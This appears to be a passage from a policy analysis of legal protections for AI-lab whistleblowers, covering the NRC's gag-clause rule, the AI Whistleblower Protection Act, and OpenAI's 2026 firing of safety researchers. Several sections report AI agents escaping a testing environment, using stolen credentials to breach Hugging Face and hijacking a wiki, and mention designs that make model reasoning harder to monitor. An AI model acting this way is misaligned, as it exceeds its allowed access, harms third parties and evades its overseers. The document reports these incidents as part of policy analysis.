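The final rule took effect on 20 April 1990. The version for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7(f), appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011). It bars any agreement affecting the terms of employment from containing a provision that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity. Protected activity includes giving the NRC or the employer information about possible violations "or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities". It also includes testifying about the nuclear safety statutes before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding.

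The rule is broader than the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which covers only reports to the SEC about securities violations. The NRC said it wanted to hear about "hazardous conditions" as well as breaches. A reactor owner therefore can't use an NDA to stop an engineer from warning the NRC about a danger that no regulation has addressed. Such a warning is the nuclear equivalent of disclosure B. The ban on retaliation is tied more closely to violations, but nuclear plants operate under so many requirements that a serious hazard will usually involve a violation.

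None of the 43 comments the NRC received supported the rule as proposed, and 36 opposed it. Companies objected most to the paperwork, because the draft would have made plant operators review settlements between their contractors and the contractors' staff. The NRC dropped that requirement but still held operators responsible if a contractor used a prohibited clause.

Some companies also worried about proprietary information, as AI labs would. The NRC replied that it had its own rules for keeping such information confidential. The most an employer could do was require employees to tell the agency that the information they disclosed might be proprietary. This rule would be sensible for AI too, if the agency receiving a lab's test results could keep them secure.

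Five commenters wanted to allow clauses that closed one route to the NRC as long as another stayed open. The NRC decided that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to distinguish acceptable restrictions from unacceptable ones, so it banned them all. It also declined to require a carve-out in every contract, because the carve-out in Polizzi's settlement had not made the restriction there acceptable. Instead, plants must post a notice informing workers of their rights.

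The rule covers only speech to the government and the employer. Commenters had asked the NRC to protect communication with everybody, but it wasn't convinced that this would do much to improve its own access to information. Commissioner Curtiss, who supported the rule reluctantly, saw no logic in covering only agreements between employers and employees if the aim was to keep information flowing. A secrecy agreement with someone outside the company could hide the same hazard.

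### How the NRC has enforced the rule

The NRC can fine a company for a prohibited clause, or suspend or revoke its licence. The SEC has no power comparable to suspending or revoking a licence in its cases against ordinary companies. In the known cases, though, the NRC has been fairly mild.

In a notice to the industry, the NRC (1998) wrote that the Labor Department had over the years made several companies amend settlement agreements that restricted safety reports, and that companies had complied by stating that nothing in the agreement limited protected activity. The notice is slightly inconsistent with the NRC's reasoning in 1990. The SEC has since punished companies whose contracts contained similar assurances alongside a clause that contradicted them.

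The rule also covers company policies. In 2013 the NRC cited Shaw Nuclear Services over a corporate code of conduct that could discourage staff from giving the agency information. Shaw had also fired a quality assurance supervisor who warned a customer about possibly faulty steel reinforcing bars. ENR's *nuclear regulators ding firm for subpar safety culture* reported that the NRC proposed a $36,400 penalty for the firing. The NRC later withdrew the penalty in a settlement with CB&I, which had bought Shaw and accepted a binding order formalising the company's commitments. In a case about retaliation alone, the agency issued an order for a $606,942 penalty against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company.

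The most recent known case concerned Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant near New York City. *Feds* (Zambito, 2024) reported that the plant's owner, Holtec, had departing workers sign severance agreements that discouraged them from testifying in proceedings that could damage the company and required them to tell Holtec if a government agency contacted them. At least seven union members signed between July 2022 and December 2023. The NRC found no evidence that the agreements had silenced anyone, but noted that the language seemed "ingrained in corporate documents" at other Holtec sites. Holtec said it had corrected the language for future agreements.

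Holtec's clause was similar to the one Macktal signed 35 years earlier, even though the nuclear industry's regulator visits regularly and can take away a licence. A prohibition evidently doesn't keep these clauses out of contracts for good, but it did give the NRC grounds to act when it found one. As with the SEC's rule, it is hard to say whether the NRC's rule has produced more safety reports.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

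Senator Grassley introduced the AI bill as S.1792 on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion, H.R.3460, in the House. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a worker could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
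- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

The second item covers dangers that break no law, and Bullock and Arnold consider it the bill's most important feature. They point out that Congress has already protected such reports in particular industries, as when railroad workers report hazardous safety conditions. The third item would suit an employee who finds a model's weights on a badly protected server. It fits a model that escapes on its own less well, because the definition refers to a person acquiring the system. An employee would have to report an escape as a danger under the second item.

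The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer that pays them. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no threshold for deaths or damage and does not limit protection to staff who work on safety. An engineer on a lab's advertising team who learned of alarming test results would be covered.

Workers could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, any member or committee of Congress, the Attorney General, or "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". That last phrase isn't limited to federal agencies, so it probably includes a state attorney general. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models and is the federal body best able to understand the report, but it may not qualify because labs have worked with it voluntarily and it has not been their regulator. A member of Congress would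 be a safer recipient.

The first item on the list is limited to federal law, so it would not cover a report that a lab had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose adding state AI laws. They support the bill, and their proposals, published in July by two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), are the most detailed attempt to improve it.

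### How a fired employee would bring a case

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could move the case to federal court, with a jury, if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The bill takes its procedure and burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers. As under SB 53, once the employee shows that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, the employer must prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same test, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that employees need not also prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

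This test could decide a dispute like the one Sayidali and colleagues describe. They report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to those concerns and accused the executive of discriminating against a male employee, which the executive denies. Under the bill, the timing would help to show that the objections contributed to the firing, and OpenAI would need strong evidence for its own explanation. The executive would still have to show that the objections concerned a violation of federal law or a mishandled danger. Gitau and colleagues propose copying California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, which would make cases like this easier for employees.

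An employee who wins would get the job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. The bill allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation, but an employee must go to the Labor Department first, and the airline law gives workers only 90 days to do that. Unless Congress writes a longer deadline into the bill, an employee who waits a year to see a lawyer may have lost the right to sue.

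Gitau and colleagues also ask for court orders that would keep whistleblowers in their jobs while a case continues. The airline procedure already partly provides this, since the Labor Department can order preliminary reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause. Federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such orders, so an explicit provision would still help.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

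The most disputed words in the AI bill, which come before "substantial and specific danger", require an employee's report to concern a failure to respond appropriately to the danger. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, federal employees may report such a danger without showing how their agency responded to it.

Gitau and colleagues want to delete this phrase. They argue that it doubles what the employee has to establish, that no federal whistleblower law defines an appropriate response, and that a lab could point to any cosmetic measure as proof that it had responded. Courts might need years to settle what the phrase means, and the first whistleblowers would bear the burden of that uncertainty.

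The argument about a double burden is somewhat overstated. The bill protects people who report conduct they "reasonably" believe meets its definition of a violation, so an employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. If a lab added a filter that its own testers had bypassed in an afternoon, a tester could easily have reasonable grounds to believe the filter was inadequate.

Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose a tester gets alarming results on Monday and writes to an agency on Tuesday, while managers are still discussing the results. The lab hasn't failed to do anything yet, so the tester might lose protection for warning the government early, when a warning would be most useful. The tester would be legally safer waiting until the lab had released the model.

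Deleting the phrase seems right. There is a respectable reason for it, since a lab that discovers a danger and shelves the model has behaved well, and Congress may not want to encourage reports about risks that a company is already handling. But an unnecessary report does little harm, because the agency can read it and close the file. If Congress keeps the phrase, it could at least protect employees who reasonably believe that the lab is about to respond inadequately.

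### Evaluators the lab does not pay

Labs often let outside organisations test a model before its release, sometimes without paying them. An evaluator at one of these organisations could discover that the lab had reported its results selectively. The bill would stop the evaluator's employer from firing them for telling an agency, because the report doesn't have to be about that employer. It would not stop the lab from cutting off the evaluator's access, since the lab neither employs nor pays them. The bill also would not protect a warning to the lab's managers, because it covers internal reports only within the worker's own company.

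Congress has faced this problem before, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Grassley was one of two senators who protested, and Congress amended the law in 2010.

Gitau and colleagues would extend the AI bill to anyone who has access to a company's non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with the company. They would also treat the lab as an employer if its contract lets it influence the person's work. These changes would cover most professional evaluators, but probably not independent researchers who test a public chatbot through an ordinary account. But Sayidali and colleagues, three of whom worked on both documents, complain that labs can suspend those accounts when the findings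 are inconvenient.

### Lost equity and missing fines

The bill refers to "back pay" without mentioning equity. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost stock options, but that a California court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that options are not wages. They want the bill to define back pay to include equity, and argue that a remedy covering only 20–30% of an employee's loss is inadequate.

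A rough calculation suggests the gap is often smaller than that. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for two years loses about $1.1 million. Double back pay comes to about $2.2 million if it includes equity and $1.1 million if it excludes equity, so even the narrow reading roughly covers the loss. But it falls badly short for senior staff with larger grants, for anyone whose shares would have risen sharply, and for anyone who, like Daniel Kokotajlo, stands to lose vested equity, which doubling future pay wouldn't replace.

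Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that would expressly define taking back equity as retaliation. The sentence should also mention exclusion from share sales, which gave OpenAI further leverage over former staff.

The bill contains no fine, so a lab that retaliates pays only what it owes the employee. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a lab with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, nearly three times the SEC's largest penalty under Rule 21F-17.

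They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Such reports are the main reason for the bill, so the higher maximum would apply in most of the cases that matter. Gitau and colleagues expect the threat of prison to deter managers, and they expect few prosecutions.

Another proposed amendment would protect foreign staff. If a lab withdrew an employee's visa sponsorship in response to a report, the government would let the employee stay and work for up to two years, and could renew that permission while the case continued.

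### Voiding the waiver but leaving the clause

Under the bill, no contract, policy or condition of employment may waive the rights it creates, and an employer can't force disputes over them into arbitration. If OpenAI's 2024 release were in force under such a law, OpenAI could not use it to defeat a retaliation claim by someone who had warned an agency, but it could still put the same clause in the next employee's contract.

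Gitau and colleagues object that this helps only people who already know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute. They propose a rule modelled on Rule 21F-17, under which no employer could "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" a protected report. The ban would cover imposing or keeping any agreement, however vague, that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict such activity".

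The proposal's suggested fine applies only to violations of subsection (a), the bill's ban on retaliation. Unless Congress puts the new rule in that subsection or extends the fine to it, the Labor Department could not penalize a lab merely for keeping a prohibited clause. SB 53 has much the same weakness.

Neither the bill nor the July proposals would require labs to tell staff about their rights. The NRC requires a posted notice, and SB 53 has its own notice requirement. Adding a similar requirement would cost little, and the notice would reach employees who signed old contracts and will never see the new contract template.

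### The case against a broader law

Trade secrets are the main reason for caution. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take valuable technical secrets to competitors with impunity. They think the bill avoids this by protecting only reports to government and within the company. Most of the July amendments keep those limits, so the objection has little force against a ban on gag clauses or a better remedy for lost equity. It applies more to the proposal to protect some public disclosures, even though that protection would cover only cases where official channels had failed or were futile, or the danger was imminent and serious.

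The bill's wording may be enough to protect secrets from careless disclosure, because it covers only a "lawful act" by the employee. A lab could argue that an employee who hands over trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law has acted unlawfully, since the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not apply.

A stronger objection is that the bill covers every employer whose staff use AI, from hospitals to trucking firms, though critics seem to have raised this less often. A violation of almost any federal law could be "committed during" the use of AI. That breadth does little harm while the bill only bans retaliation, because a company can comply by not punishing anyone. It would matter more if a company could lose 1% of its revenue for failing to update an old employment contract. Congress could set a low fine for careless wording and reserve the large one for retaliation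 and threats, or it could apply the contract rule only to frontier developers.

There is also a political argument for a modest bill. Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that the bill had met no substantial resistance from industry, and that some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation liked whistleblower protections because they impose so few duties. Prison terms and revenue-based fines could weaken that support. The ban on gag clauses probably would not, since a lab could comply by editing its templates. The nuclear industry objected strongly to the NRC's version of the ban in 1989, but mostly to paperwork that the agency then removed.

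### What has happened in Congress

The Senate version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still with the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in July 2026, 14 months after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors for the House version and no action after its introduction.

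In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by introducing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues, writing on 20 August, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors. To become law, such an amendment must be added to the Senate's bill and survive negotiations with the House, where leaders often remove provisions unrelated to defence.

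The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues rate it below the other two proposals, saying it meets good practice only "to an extent". They find the same gaps in all three on gag clauses, unpaid testers and lost equity.

Three more recent proposals mainly cover testing and releasing models. According to Transformer's December survey, Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Even without a rule on gag clauses, they would help whistleblowers by creating an agency that could act on their warnings.

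### Disclosure B under three versions of federal law

A lab's safety tester might find that a model could help a novice kill many people, and write to a federal agency even though the lab has broken no law.

Current federal law gives the tester almost no protection. Securities law would protect the tester only if there were a false statement to investors, and section 211 protects only nuclear workers. Any protection has to come from the state where the tester works. The table compares current law with the bill as introduced and as Gitau and colleagues would amend it.

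| Situation | Federal law now | Bill as introduced | Bill with the July 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab fires the tester for a warning sent after it released the model with weak safeguards | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| Lab fires the tester for a warning sent while managers were still deciding what to do | No protection | Uncertain | Protected |
| Lab cuts off an unpaid outside evaluator who sent the same warning | No protection | No protection | Protected if a written agreement gave access |
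| Lab keeps a clause that forbids such warnings | Mostly allowed if it exempts reports to the SEC | Allowed, but no defence to a retaliation claim | Prohibited |

The bill as introduced would most help a tester who has decided to speak and whose lab has already released the model. The amendments would do more for people who act early, work outside the lab, or are unsure whether their contract lets them speak.

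Neither version gives the agency any power over the model. An AI tester's warning might therefore go to an agency that can only pass it on, whereas the NRC, which receives nuclear engineers' warnings, can shut down a reactor. The MONITOR Act would come closest to the nuclear system, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If Congress created such a requirement, it could also copy the NRC's rule on contracts and let the regulator withhold approval from a lab that used prohibited clauses.

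## Telling outside evaluators, the press or the public

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who warn the government or their own managers, and most American whistleblower laws go no further. But staff at a frontier lab can have good reasons to tell someone else. An outside evaluator may judge a test result better than any agency, and a journalist can alert people whom a confidential report would not reach.

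Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group. The three deny sharing anything confidential. Their firing is probably the closest real case so far to disclosure C, in which an employee gives test results to an evaluator.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired had worked on its investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents behind the attack had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach (Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

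OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had six days. Huo reports that their findings helped clarify the scale of the attack and the extent of the agents' misbehaviour, but that they called their investigation "brief".

In September OpenAI seemed ready to give evaluators more access. On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it. By Koch's account, OpenAI fired the researchers two days after Brockman signed.

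### What each side says about the firings

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The reasons are in dispute. OpenAI has not said publicly what each researcher did, so the only individual explanations are the researchers' own, given in posts on X and in an open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

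| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
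| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told Huo that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard when OpenAI dismissed him. He says the company put nothing in writing, so there may be no document to settle this.

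Later reports added detail without resolving the dispute. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The setting is weak evidence of a leak, because many people who care about privacy use it and it may also have deleted messages that would have cleared the researchers.

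Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken written rules that their colleagues also ignored, and OpenAI may have enforced those rules because it disliked their outside contacts. Korbak and colleagues wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", which would make honest mistakes more likely. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In the memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

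Within days, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, although no one outside the company knew what the three researchers had shared. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, but as of early December 2026 OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

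### Whom the law lets employees tell

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, posted about the case soon after the firings. In the post, which Nolan reproduces, Bullock wrote that California law generally protects whistleblowers from being fired only if they tell the government or someone inside the company. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one, but took no position on whether OpenAI had done the right thing.

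The law protects some disclosures to outsiders, depending on the subject. California's Silenced No More Act lets former employees tell anyone about conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful, and labour law protects some public complaints about working conditions. Neither gives much protection to someone warning of a danger to the public that breaks no law.

Korbak may not need a whistleblower law to justify talking to METR, because an employee who shares information with the company's permission does not break a confidentiality clause. It is harder to determine what the permission covered. A technical contact might be clearly authorized to explain the logs of an incident but not to describe an unreleased model, and a useful conversation could easily move from the logs to the model.

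Even an employee who acted within their authority could lose their job. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights are an obvious example, and detailed test results could be another. An employee who reveals a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges even if they never signed an NDA.

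The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects whistleblowers from both, but only if they tell an official or a lawyer in confidence, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under the wording LawAI quotes, they may tell the official "either directly or indirectly".

The Act separately protects people who disclose trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and it blocks claims under both state and federal trade secret law. It does not mention claims for breach of contract, so someone who signed an NDA may need another defence against those.

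The immunity can also be hard to use at the start of a case. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to a lawyer. The employee claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the suit because the employee had not yet shown what the documents contained or that they were meant for reporting a violation.

The reference to lawyers still helps a worried employee. Someone who suspects that a release violated the lab's safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53, can show a lawyer the relevant results and ask whether it did.

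An outside evaluator is not an official and is usually not a lawyer. An employee might argue that giving results to an evaluator who promptly forwards them to an agency counts as telling the agency "indirectly". This argument seems untested, and it would be weak if the employee also wanted the evaluator's own opinion or hoped the evaluator would pressure the lab, because the disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate the violation.

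### When a court may refuse to enforce an NDA

Employees have another possible defence if a lab sues them for breaking an NDA. An American court can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with an important public policy, even if no statute voids the clause. The judge weighs the reasons for enforcing the promise against the harm enforcement would do. Relevant factors include how strongly statutes and earlier rulings support the policy, how serious the misconduct is and how directly the contract would conceal it.

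This defence has sometimes protected disclosures to private parties. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company had promised to keep its findings about a client's oil well confidential. It found that the well slanted under a neighbour's land, and the neighbour learned of this. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped hide the taking of the neighbour's oil.

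In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a departing employee had copied about 11 gigabytes of company files to support a claim that the company had defrauded the government. The federal appeals court that covers California saw some merit in a public-policy exception but declined to apply it, because the employee had taken so many files without showing that the claim required them.

A lab employee can learn from these cases to take as little as possible, but would still struggle to predict the result of a lawsuit. LawAI notes that even a lawyer may be unable to say in advance whether such protections apply, because so much depends on how a particular court applies the law to the facts. Prediction is harder still when the danger breaks no law. The employee would argue that the public has an overwhelming interest in avoiding mass casualties. The lab would answer that California's legislature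 considered exactly this danger in SB 53 and chose to protect reports to officials and managers, so a judge should not extend that protection to reports to evaluators and journalists.

Few such disputes produce a ruling that could guide later employees. OpenAI's 2024 release sent disputes to private arbitration, and many lawsuits settle. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, broke a confidentiality agreement in 1995 by giving CBS an interview about the dangers of the company's cigarettes. Brown & Williamson sued him but dropped the case as part of the tobacco industry's 1997 settlement talks with the states, so no court decided whether the agreement could lawfully have kept him quiet.

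### The case for protecting wider disclosure

Officials may be unable to act on a warning. In August 2026 Casar and other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about its security incidents and sought testimony under oath from the heads of AI companies. Only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, could make the testimony happen, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic sent some information, but both sent less than the lawmakers had requested, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Casar, 2026).

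In a more specific example, the October letter states that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers cited the New York Times and complained that OpenAI's reply to their earlier questions had not mentioned the warnings. If the report is accurate, Congress got important safety information from a newspaper that it had not obtained by questioning the company.

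Officials sometimes have more power. California's Attorney General could issue a subpoena and later sue, and Nolan reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But those powers mostly depend on a possible breach of law, so they give less reassurance to an employee whose lab has found a danger the law permits and decided to accept it.

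Outside evaluators also have expertise that many agencies lack. METR and Redwood produced a useful account of a complicated attack after only six days with the records. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The company had reportedly known about the hijacking for months. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that under voluntary self-policing, a company shares only what it wants to. Such selective sharing would be harder if employees could lawfully talk to evaluators.

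Employees may also have little time to report a danger. OpenAI said on 29 October that when it replayed the July incident, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours in advance. An employee who saw such an alert and could not persuade managers to act would have little more than a day, and few agencies could assess a complaint that quickly. The most useful person to call might be someone at Hugging Face, but none of the American whistleblower laws list such a person as a recipient of disclosures.

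### The case against

The main objection here is also theft, the risk that Bullock and Arnold saw in an overly broad law. LawAI warns that if a law covered every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and algorithms by hiring someone with access to them. This is a decisive objection to protecting all disclosures regardless of who receives them, but a law could easily exclude disclosures to competitors, and an employee rarely needs to hand over weights to show that a model is dangerous.

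Disclosure is harder when the details are dangerous. A test report showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen may include the prompts that got past its safeguards, and perhaps the model's answers. Publishing the report could cause the harm the employee fears. A competent evaluator could probably keep it secure, but a newsroom might not recognise which details are dangerous.

The October dispute suggests that an employee cannot always describe a danger without disclosing the method. One of the researchers' concerns was that AI companies might adopt designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An employee warning about such a design would have to reveal something about it, and the design might be among the lab's most valuable secrets. Publicity can also hinder people who are trying to reduce a risk. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information about one such design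 to the press, and say that the resulting article undermined their efforts to agree limits between companies.

LawAI's earlier guide suggests a reason, missing from Bullock's short post, to leave disclosure to private groups unprotected. The guide proposes a government office or hotline with experience in handling sensitive AI information. If employees were protected only when they reported to it, they could still report serious dangers, and companies would have less to fear for their secrets. Someone who accepts this view would try to improve the official channel before opening others.

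Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues take the opposite view, proposing an amendment that would protect public disclosure, but only where official channels are futile or have failed, or the danger is imminent and serious. Their position may be closer to Bullock's than it looks, since Bullock was writing about private disclosures in general and the amendment is a last resort. They differ over what should happen when the government knows about a danger and does nothing. Protecting only official reports leaves the final decision with officials. The amendment would let an employee appeal to the public, but the employee may have misjudged the danger, or officials may have had good reasons for staying quiet.

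On this point, the case for the amendment is stronger than the case against it as long as no American agency has clear authority to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Congress created such an agency and it responded promptly, the case for going public would be much weaker.

### Designs between secrecy and publicity

Legislators could protect disclosure to approved evaluators. A public body would keep a list of organisations that can store sensitive results securely, accept a legal duty of confidence and do no work for rival developers. Employees could take evidence of a serious danger to any organisation on the list without facing dismissal, a contract claim or a trade secret claim. The law should also protect the evaluators, because someone who knowingly receives a trade secret from a person with a duty to keep it can be liable under trade secret law.

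A list would reduce the uncertainty that the fired researchers complained about. If METR had been on it, Korbak would have known he could discuss a serious danger with METR, regardless of OpenAI's changing policies. Balesni's contacts about industry-wide commitments might have fallen outside the rule, because they were partly an effort to influence policy. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover private messages to a single researcher at Redwood, since the list would be of little use unless the organisation received the information through a secure channel.

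The weakness of reporting to outside evaluators is that they depend on labs for access to models. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see. An evaluator that expected to lose access might refuse to look at unauthorised results. The law would therefore have to stop labs from cutting off evaluators for receiving a protected report. Employees would also need several evaluators to choose from. The White House accord calls for each company to find a partner evaluator, and if that partner were the only permitted recipient, the lab would in effect choose who could hear complaints about it.

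Alternatively, employees could report to a government office that brings in evaluators when it needs them. This combines the government's authority with the evaluators' knowledge, and it fits existing trade secret law better because the information goes to an official first. Congress would still have to extend that law's immunity to reports of dangers that involve no legal violation. Officials who didn't want to find a problem could also avoid asking evaluators for help. A deadline would partly solve this by letting the employee go directly to an approved evaluator if the office had not begun a review within, say, 30 days.

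Public disclosure needs stricter conditions because nobody can reverse it. "Futile" and "imminent" are risky words for an employee to rely on, since a court would interpret them only after the employee had spoken. European rules protect some disclosures to the press but have a similar problem. American legislators could make the employee's decision easier by setting a fixed waiting period, with an exception for emergencies, and by protecting only disclosures of information the public needs to understand the danger.

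A narrower emergency rule could let employees warn whoever a model is about to harm. In the Hugging Face case, an employee could have told Hugging Face's security team which systems the agents were attacking. The warning would have revealed few of OpenAI's secrets, and the team would have had good reason to act on it. Such a rule would not cover a danger to the public at large, such as a pathogen, because there would be no particular victim to warn.

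### Disclosures C and D under each design

The table covers a case in which the lab has broken no law, its tests show a danger of mass casualties, and the employee works in California.

| Rule | C: an employee gives test results to an evaluator | D: a former employee gives them to a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Generally unprotected | Generally unprotected |
| Approved evaluators | Protected if the evaluator is on the list | Unprotected |
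| Government office that consults evaluators | Unprotected if sent directly; protected through the office | Unprotected |
| Public disclosure as a last resort | Probably protected if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent | Protected on the same conditions, perhaps without technical details |
| Right to warn an identifiable target | Unprotected | Unprotected |

Telling an outside evaluator is the easier case for reform. The evaluator can keep the results confidential and may be best able to judge whether the employee is right. Letting employees talk to evaluators on an approved list would expose little that a lab could legitimately want to protect, especially now that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators more access.

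The speaker in D has already left the lab and so can't lose the job, but can still lose equity or be sued. A ban on retaliation that covers only current staff would therefore do little for them. They need a law that voids the NDA for this disclosure and gives them immunity from trade secret claims. The journalist is much safer. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because the host had played no part in the recording. A newspaper that published the results could often rely on the same principle, but the lab could still sue the person who supplied them.

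Even a good last-resort rule should probably not protect D's disclosure of the complete results. A former employee could instead tell the journalist that the model failed a particular test, that managers knew and that an agency had taken no action. A lab can deny a summary more easily than a document, but an approved evaluator could examine the full results in confidence and confirm to the journalist that the summary is accurate.

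## Why clauses that cannot be enforced still keep people silent

A law that voids an NDA changes what a judge would do if the lab sued. Long before any lawsuit, an employee has to decide whether to speak, often without a lawyer. An employee who wrongly thinks the clause is valid will probably obey it, and even one who knows it is void can still lose a job, a visa or unvested shares by speaking.

The best evidence on how people respond to unenforceable clauses comes from non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor after they leave. California and a few other states refuse to enforce them, but employers there use them anyway, so researchers can study how the clauses affect people even when courts won't enforce them.

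### What void non-compete clauses do

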